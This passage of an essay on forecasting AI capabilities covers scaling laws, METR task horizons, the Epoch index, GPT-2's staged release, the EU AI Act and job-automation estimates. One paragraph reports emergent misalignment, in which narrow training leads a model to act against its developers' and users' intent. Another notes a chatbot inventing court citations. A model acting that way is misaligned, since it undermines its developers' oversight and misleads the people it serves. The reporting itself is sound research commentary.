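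A laboratory that had tried either technique only on small models would have had good reason to drop it. So researchers who test only small models may miss both an ability and the technique that brings it out. These thresholds were not fixed, however, as another team soon showed when it got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions.

Performance can improve without a larger model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness. If OpenAI had designed that harness a year later, the same gain would have looked like a sudden advance by an old model.

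Evidence from many models shows that such gains vary by task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. They estimated the score that the better models at each amount of pre-training compute reached after all later training. They fitted these estimates to earlier models and checked them against newer ones.

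The estimates had an error below 2% on four of six benchmarks. In mathematics, though, the score attainable with a given pre-training budget kept rising. Better data or later training could explain this, as could contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test problems in training. Zhang's team also examined contamination.

The stable results on the other benchmarks are evidence that not every model has a large amount of untapped ability on every task. A forecaster who relied on the older estimates would have predicted most of these test results well but underestimated those in mathematics.

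Developers can look for some hidden abilities in advance. Berti and colleagues describe a method by Snell and others in which researchers train small models further on a task. If the ability appears early, the researchers can estimate when a larger model will have it without the extra training. The method works only for models up to about four times the scale of those tested.

Like the hinting method, it also starts with a task someone has chosen. Wei's team acknowledged that researchers probably do not know all the tasks that language models can perform through prompting. Users may therefore discover abilities that no forecaster had considered.

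### Side effects of training

A junk-mail filter does one job, so more training can only make it better or worse at sorting mail. A multi-task model uses the same parameters for many jobs. Training that improves it at one task may change how it does another, and the developers may not think to check.

Berti and colleagues report that Elhady and others adapted Llama 2, an English-centred language model from Meta, to Basque, Arabic and Indonesian. They trained one version only on text in the new language and another on a mix that included 20% English. Both became about equally good at predicting text in the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests in that language differed by as much as seven percentage points. In Basque, the score of the version trained with some English jumped eight points partway through training, while the other version's score never rose sharply.

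The researchers traced the gap to an ability that neither version was deliberately trained for. They built a test without natural language in which a model had to infer a rule, such as picking the largest number in a list, from a few examples. After 2,000 training steps, the version without English had lost nearly all of this ability, while the version with English had kept over 94% of it.

This loss of ability was hard to foresee from Du's results, which suggested that models with the same loss would have the same abilities. But Du's team compared models trained on the same mixture of text, and Elhady's team changed the mixture. When Lourie and colleagues describe the link between loss and ability, they include the condition that the mixture stays the same. A small change in the training data can break a rule that otherwise works well.

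Including English for only the first tenth of training was enough to restore the progress on the multiple-choice tests. The researchers could find this fix because they had a test that revealed a problem they could not have seen from the loss alone.

Training can have side effects on how a model behaves as well as on what it can do. Berti and colleagues report that training on a narrow task, or on data with a small amount of contamination, can make a model act against what its developers or users intend across a wide range of situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A safety test confined to the task in the latest training run could therefore miss the most serious change.

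The balance of training data can also determine whether a model learns something at all. Berti's team describes experiments in which Gu's team mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a threshold proportion of biographies, a model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above the threshold, it began to learn them, and the threshold was lower for larger models. Gu's team found a formula for the threshold and checked it on facts from Wikipedia, so this kind of sudden change is partly predictable.

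### Forecasting failures before broad methods

AI forecasts also failed badly when people wrote programs by hand for particular jobs. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. If experts were this wrong before broad learning methods existed, recent surprises may show only that people are bad at forecasting AI.

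Simon's record shows that a forecast can fail without breadth, but breadth may still make a difference, because forecasts can fail for more than one reason. Simon also made a different type of error. He expected capabilities too early, while the mechanisms above mostly produce capabilities sooner than anyone expects.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) claims that capabilities now often emerge faster than experts expect. Even if this is true, the breadth of learning methods may not be the reason. Experts who remember decades of failed promises may have become too cautious, and such forecasters will be surprised by fast progress in narrow systems too.

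*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes a bad forecast from an event that is hard to forecast by defining unpredictability as the average error of the best forecast available with a given set of methods and resources. A better method can therefore make an event more predictable even if the event itself hasn't changed. Some error may remain however good the method is. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is a 70% chance of heads, which has an average Brier score of 0.21, where zero is perfect.

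The paper illustrates the difference with six self-driving cars, all of which succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, so passengers can tell which trips to avoid. Another fails with no obvious pattern. The first car is more predictable even though both have the same average success rate, just as the 20 fields had the same average number of breakthroughs whether or not they shared a method.

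By this definition, some of the surprise about language models came from poor forecasting methods, since Van Adrichem's team greatly reduced the error without changing the models they were predicting. Zhao's results suggest that another part may be irreducible, because nobody can tell from a model's size alone which seeds will succeed.

Forecasters of general-purpose AI systems must work out which capabilities to ask about, as well as when they will arrive. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that these systems have no single task or specification to check them against. Simon did not have this problem with chess, because everyone agreed on what it meant for a computer to become champion and he only had to predict when it would happen.

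To find out how much breadth matters, researchers could ask the same people to forecast the capabilities of both single-purpose systems and multi-task models, looking equally far ahead and with similar information about each. If the errors were about the same size, a general weakness at forecasting would explain them better than breadth would. Larger errors for the multi-task models would support premise 2, especially if the forecasters missed advances in many unrelated fields at the same time.

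Researchers could also ask forecasters to list the new capabilities they expect from a model before its developers train it, then count the important new capabilities the trained model has that weren't on the list. Forecasters would have to write their lists in advance because once people know what a model can do, they can easily find an earlier trend that seems to have pointed to it.

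## What scaling laws and trend lines can predict

A shared learning method may also make AI easier to forecast. If 20 fields depend on the same method, a forecaster can watch one method instead of 20. Developers know how much data and compute they use, so they can measure how average performance changes with both and extend the curve to the next, larger model. This is the main counter-argument to premise 2, and good evidence supports it for average performance. It is less clear how much a forecast of the average helps predict any one capability.

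### Predicting loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) They then fitted this formula to the results:

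L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pre-training loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss an ideal model would still have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

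For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. Splitting ten times the compute evenly means multiplying each by the square root of ten, which gives about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The loss is then

L = 1.690 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives a probability of about 14% to the token that actually comes next. At 1.86 this rises to about 15.5%, and an ideal model would reach about 18%. Someone who knew both losses exactly wouldn't know whether the larger model could find a bug in a program or summarise a court judgment.

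The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. A larger model has to be trained on less text, and the best split minimises the sum of the two penalties. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the algebra. If a and b are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as compute grows, so tokens and parameters should grow at about the same rate.

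Hoffmann's team tested this advice at a much larger scale. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The team used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size but learned from more than four times as much text. They report that Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The advice therefore held at almost 200 times the compute of the largest runs in one of the three sets of experiments behind it.

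"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) showed that an earlier scaling law was wrong. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) had implied that developers with ten times the compute should make a model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Its experiments used the same number of training tokens and the same training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. Laboratories followed the law's smooth curve for about two years and built models that were too large for the amount of text they used.

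Hoffmann's constants needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original plots and found that the published formula did not fit it. The software that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's paper had also rounded the results too much. Margins of error as narrow as those published would have required over 600,000 experiments, but the original team probably ran fewer than 500. The corrected fit agreed with Hoffmann's two other methods, so the advice to increase model size and data together still held.

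Rounding matters because the formula raises very large numbers to small powers. An exponent published as 0.28 could have been anything from 0.275 to 0.285 before rounding. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the last term is about 0.19 at the low end of that range and 0.14 at the high end. That difference is more than half the improvement from ten times the compute.

According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the original procedure searched for the constants from each of 4,500 starting points on a grid of possible values and kept the result that best matched the data. A formula that fits past models well may still extrapolate poorly. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones, the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

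### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

Developers have a practical reason to care about such forecasts. They can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they have to make most of their choices on small ones. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results. It fitted the formula

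L = aC^b + c

to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. C is compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and b is negative, so loss falls as compute rises. The test text was OpenAI's own program code, which the company had kept out of the training data. The prediction was highly accurate.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of the problems in a standard programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. This is closer to predicting a capability, but the company had chosen the test in advance, and its smaller models could already solve some of the problems.

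Other abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, models had to classify a person's decision to take a bet as right or wrong, given the odds and the outcome. The correct answer depends on the odds, since a good bet can lose. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster who extended it would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

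In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI laboratory, had already based an argument on this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, two of the guests in the 2019 interview, were co-authors. The paper argues that developers are willing to pay for a larger model because they can predict that it will be better on average, but they can't predict which abilities it will have, what people will ask it to do or what it will produce. On this view, scaling laws are a tool for dealing with the policy problem but also contribute to it, because predictable average improvement encourages companies to build and release systems with unpredictable abilities.

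Another limit is that models can improve with little change in pre-training loss. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of a series of its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though the models were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the task horizon rose from about four minutes to about six hours. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to post-training and to models that reason at length before they answer.

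Someone who had known both models' losses in advance might have forecast three years of stagnation. The comparison is imperfect because it used only a small amount of test text and OpenAI's two models split text into tokens differently. Pre-training also began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Still, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

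### From loss to particular tasks

Scores on multiple-choice exams are hard to predict from scale, even though a model that gets better at predicting text should give more probability to the right answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the wrong answers, whose probabilities also change with scale. For example, a small model might give 5% to the right option and 4% to the most likely wrong one, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give them 10% and 12%, so it answers incorrectly despite giving the right option twice the probability. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting how the probability of every wrong option changes.

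Another approach uses the scores of published models instead of training new ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a few underlying measures of ability accounted for most of the differences between models on standard benchmarks. They could use these measures to predict performance on more complex tasks, including some where progress had looked sudden. They could also predict how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents, which carry out a series of actions, from the same models' scores on simpler tests. Capabilities are therefore correlated to some extent, which forecasters can use.

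A 2025 analysis by Lourie, Hu and Cho found that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A general measure of ability may still predict most scores reasonably well, but a developer who wants to predict performance on one particular task, tested in one particular way, has a poor chance of finding a dependable curve.

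Scaling laws for pre-training do not cover reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what a finished model can do. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues found that scores during reinforcement learning tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then reaching a plateau. Some changes to the training recipe raised the plateau, while others mainly helped the model reach it sooner. With a stable recipe, the researchers could estimate the later results of a long run from its early part. Their main measure was success on unseen problems similar to those in training. A developer can therefore forecast how much a model will improve at the kind of mathematics it is trained on, but not what it may learn to do elsewhere.

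### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters outside AI laboratories mostly work with benchmark scores. A single benchmark stops being useful once models reach the top of its scale, usually within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks so that researchers can compare old models with new ones.

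Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into an index. If some models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, Epoch can estimate how much harder the second is. It can then compare a model tested only on the easy benchmark with one tested only on the hard benchmark. A model gets a higher index value for doing well on harder benchmarks.

Epoch AI acknowledges that an index value is abstract on its own, and fits a curve for each benchmark to convert the value into an expected score. In Epoch's data, for example, one version of GPT-5 mini has an index value of about 142. It scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. The index summarises both results, but a reader needs the curves to estimate either score from the index value.

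Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index with an overall score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A customer who used the overall scores to choose a model for writing software would have chosen Astra over Fable 5.1, the stronger model for that work.

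The pace of the index has been fairly steady. Epoch puts growth at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported. Anthropic's results are less steady. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. They estimated that Anthropic's version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

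METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI. If that is right, a forecaster who measured only compute would have missed the acceleration, which weakens the claim that the inputs to a shared method are easy to track. Outsiders can't fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Some of Anthropic's fast growth may also have come from catching up with its competitors.

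AI also progresses faster in some subjects than in others. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and labs have focused their training. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check.

### METR's task horizon

To calculate task horizons, METR pays skilled contractors to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating task length to the agent's probability of success, and the agent's horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

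In simplified form, the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% task horizon and s is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and s is 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% task horizon would be one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

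A task horizon does not identify which tasks of a given length an agent can do. GPT-5 had a 50% task horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The number also doesn't measure how long an agent can work by itself or how much of a job it can take over. The contractors come to each task without the background knowledge an employee would have, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that computers score all of them automatically, none requires the agent to deal with other agents, and few involve a limited budget or mistakes with serious consequences. METR lists these differences itself and found that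 agents did worse on messier tasks.

Some data from inside the laboratories suggests a large gap between benchmark-based estimates and AI's performance on research tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart and the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured, since an expert who knows the project can be much faster than METR's contractors. Naam reports estimates of that difference as high as tenfold, which would still leave a gap of three or four times.

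Naam also argues that real progress is much slower than the forecasts, but OpenAI's figures are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which means the task length at which they succeeded 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. This comparison is rough because researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do in the meantime. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

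### Why METR doubts values above 16 hours

METR needs both shorter and longer tasks to locate the task length at which an agent fails half the time. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. When an agent solves nearly all the tasks, the few it fails determine the result. METR also has to estimate how long many of the longest tasks take, because it doesn't have reliable times from people who completed them.

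Claude Opus 4.6 reached this limit in February, with a task horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included several open-ended tasks, one of which was to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reported that METR staff found none of the models' results on that task useful.

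Errors in the human task times affect the level of AI time horizons more than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in those times. A large systematic error could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how quickly they double.

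The slope can still be hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased as task length rose from two minutes to 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the past growth in task horizons may reflect progress through the range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult.

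*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a broader version of this objection. Each degree Celsius is the same size step in temperature, but no scale of AI capability has equal steps. A straight line on a chart of capability scores can therefore support a forecast of the next score without showing that capability itself is growing at a constant rate.

### Extrapolating five years

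METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the task horizon measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) said the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. Both figures are reasonable and rest on much the same data, so the choice between them depends on how much weight a forecaster gives to recent years.

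The table starts from a 50% task horizon of 16 hours and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Years ahead | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months | Second figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 hours | 128 hours | 2.4 |
| 2 | 172 hours | 1,024 hours | 5.9 |
| 5 | About 6,000 hours (3 working years) | About 520,000 hours (over 250 working years) | 86 |
| 10 | 2.3 million hours (about 1,200 working years) | 17 billion hours (over 8 million working years) | 7,400 |

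The five-year forecasts start from the same value and differ by a factor of about 86 only because they use different trends. An error in the starting value would matter much less. If the true figure were 2.3 times higher or lower than 16 hours, each forecast value would be reached five to eight months early or late. But even a small error in the doubling time compounds. A margin of 10% either side of four months, about the most that ErnestScribbler's reanalysis allows, gives five-year forecasts that differ by a factor of eight.

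The larger numbers are also hard to interpret. Nobody has timed a person on a task that takes 520,000 hours, or 250 working years, and most projects of that size involve many people working at once. METR counts work as a single task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. It is unclear how many tasks that long exist by that definition, or how anyone would check whether an AI had completed one.

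Even a one-year forecast can look wrong quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest 50% task horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The leading model was then at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. She had chosen a trend between the two in the table, and a doubling time of four months would have given 40 hours. If her forecast was too low, it was by a modest factor, and METR's older tasks could not have settled whether it was.

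A government planning for the next year or two could work with errors of this size. It could assume that AI systems will handle software tasks several times longer than today's, and prepare for both trends. The trends would help much less in predicting whether the next model could design a useful experiment or break into a particular kind of computer system, because two tasks of the same length can differ completely in difficulty for an AI. For ten years ahead, either kind of forecast needs assumptions as well as the trend, about whether spending on compute will keep growing, how much AI will speed up its own development, and whether progress on tasks that software can check will spread to those that need judgment.

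## From new capabilities to consequences for policy

Even with a perfect forecast of AI capabilities, a government would not know what to prepare for. The effects of a new capability also depend on who adopts it, what it costs them, what they want it for and how other people respond. According to Premise 3, these effects are harder to foresee when they come from a broad method than from a single-purpose tool.

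Suppose criminals send a million fraudulent emails. Filters let 10% through, and one in a thousand recipients falls for the fraud, which makes 100 victims. A language model that writes twice as convincingly would raise the number to 200. With the same model, the number would fall to 40 if email companies responded with filters that let only 2% through, or rise to 2,000 if the filters didn't change and the lower cost of writing led criminals to send ten times as many emails.

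In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Clark said it was good that AI applies everywhere, but extremely bad for policy. He thought AI was creating new problems and worsening ones governments already had, such as unfairness in criminal justice and discrimination in insurance. The old problems are easier to plan for, because a country that already bans discrimination by insurers has someone whose job is to ask how insurers use AI.

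### General-purpose technologies and the Collingridge dilemma

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identified three properties of general-purpose technologies: many industries use them, they keep improving for a long time, and they make it worthwhile for those industries to invent new things. The transistor made a tiny hearing aid possible, for example, but somebody still had to design one. Even an economist who knew in advance how good transistors would become would still have had to guess what thousands of companies would build with them.

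In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that while a technology is still easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that this is because people and institutions have by then adjusted to the technology, and some of them have an interest in keeping it. For example, a city that has built its suburbs around the car cannot easily switch to trams.

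A broad method could make both halves of the dilemma worse, because it has more uses to learn about and more people with a stake in them. It may also help a regulator. If a hundred industries depend on models from a handful of companies, one rule for those companies affects all hundred industries.

Genus and Stirling list several of Collingridge's remedies for the dilemma, such as keeping more than one technical option open. They add that experience of similar decisions may be enough to avoid the big mistakes, even when nobody yet knows how the new technology will work in practice.

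### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI made an unusually explicit forecast of misuse when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It also allowed for other uses "we can't yet anticipate".

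OpenAI published only a small version at first. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time so that people could study each before the next came out. It also gave selected research partners early access to the larger versions. It released the last version on 5 November, according to the technology news site Synced (2019).

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
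|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from surveys by researchers at Cornell University. Doubling the model's size in the last step added only 0.19 points, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the full model.

Some findings were more worrying. In the August follow-up, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which samples to show, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's writing. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that further training could make the model produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists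 or anarchists.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and warned that this was not accurate enough to use by itself. If 1% of a million posts were synthetic and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones, it would flag 9,500 synthetic posts and 49,500 genuine ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. With 99.9% accuracy on both kinds of post, about one in eleven flags would be wrong.

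By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for either. This is weak evidence that the full model was harmless, because OpenAI had only just released it to the public and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

It is also unclear how much the delay achieved. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. But Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI held back their own larger models, so OpenAI's example may have delayed the spread of such models more than its secrecy did.

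In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, described the reaction to GPT-2 among academic language researchers as largely negative. He said critics argued that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. OpenAI's own report was more favourable. According to MIT Technology Review, the report concluded that staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating and had helped the company anticipate malicious uses.

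### What people did with AI-written text

The misuses on OpenAI's list did happen, mostly with later and better models. In May 2024 the company said it had shut down five covert influence operations, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli firm, that had used its models to write comments and articles. None seemed to have gained much of an audience that way. In a phishing experiment that Heiding and colleagues published the same year, 54% of recipients clicked the link in fully automated emails, the same share as for emails written by human experts.

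But many of the most common uses were not on the list of dangers. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 26% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, twice the share a year earlier, and schools had to rethink homework. In 2023 a New York judge fined lawyers who had submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a model had helped write about 18% of the text in American consumers' financial complaints in late 2024. Regulators might welcome those complaints, or might receive more than they can read.

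OpenAI's list of beneficial uses was also incomplete. It included writing assistants, better chatbots, translation and speech recognition, but not programming. Within months an outside developer had used GPT-2 to build Deep TabNine, which suggests code as someone types. OpenAI recorded it in its August timeline. By 2026, AI capabilities were further along in software engineering than in any other profession.

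A government that relied on the 2019 list would have prepared for real dangers, but several years early, and would have had no plan for schools or courts. Forecasters could foresee the broad outline but not the timing or relative importance of the uses. The model's breadth seems to have made forecasting harder. A system that could only translate would have affected translators and their customers, so a forecaster would at least have known whom to ask.

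### How the EU AI Act came to cover models with no single use

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider had in mind. It banned a few uses and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, assessing borrowers and controlling critical infrastructure, but almost none for uses such as filtering junk mail.

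This worked for single-purpose tools. But a language model can rank job applicants and write birthday poems, and its developer may have intended neither. If another company builds a hiring tool on it, neither company knows both how the model was trained and what it is being used for.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Member governments agree their position, which covers general-purpose AI |
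| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, with duties for developers of "foundation models" |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans take effect |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models take effect |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment delays the high-risk duties |
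| 2 August 2026 | Start date in the Act for the Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses take effect (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products take effect (originally 2 August 2027) |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 months after the proposal, and the Parliament wrote its duties for foundation models in the months that followed. But ignorance of the technology does not fully explain the gap in the original text. OpenAI had published GPT-3 almost a year before the proposal. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, which represents member governments, circulated a draft that mentioned general-purpose systems but largely exempted them. So officials knew such systems existed, and at first judged that the law could place responsibility on whoever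 put them to a particular use.

The final Act regulates AI models as well as their uses. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

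A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By this estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it. OpenAI Five used about 1/150 of the threshold.

Compute is useful because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be used for, but it measures danger poorly. For example, training compute would not reflect GPT-6 Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 from a different harness. The legislators partly allowed for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold, and by letting a developer argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

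The 2026 delay happened because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties that depended on them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties was due. The rules that legislators added last therefore came into effect more than two years before the high-risk rules at the centre of the original proposal. The delay is evidence for premise 4, that institutions are slow. The rewriting between 2021 and 2023 is better evidence for premise 3, because legislators were adapting a law designed around specific uses to a product that had no particular use.

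### Which jobs looked safe in 2013

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne worked with other researchers to judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model on those judgments to score 702 occupations. They didn't try to predict how many jobs would disappear.

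*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) matched 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to the tasks in each occupation, and scored how well the chatbot's work overlapped with the job.

| Occupation | Probability of automation, 2013 | Overlap with chatbot use, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | Among the highest |
| Roofers | 90% | Among the lowest |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | Highest of all |
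| Writers and authors | 4% | Among the highest |
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | 0.4% | Among the lowest |

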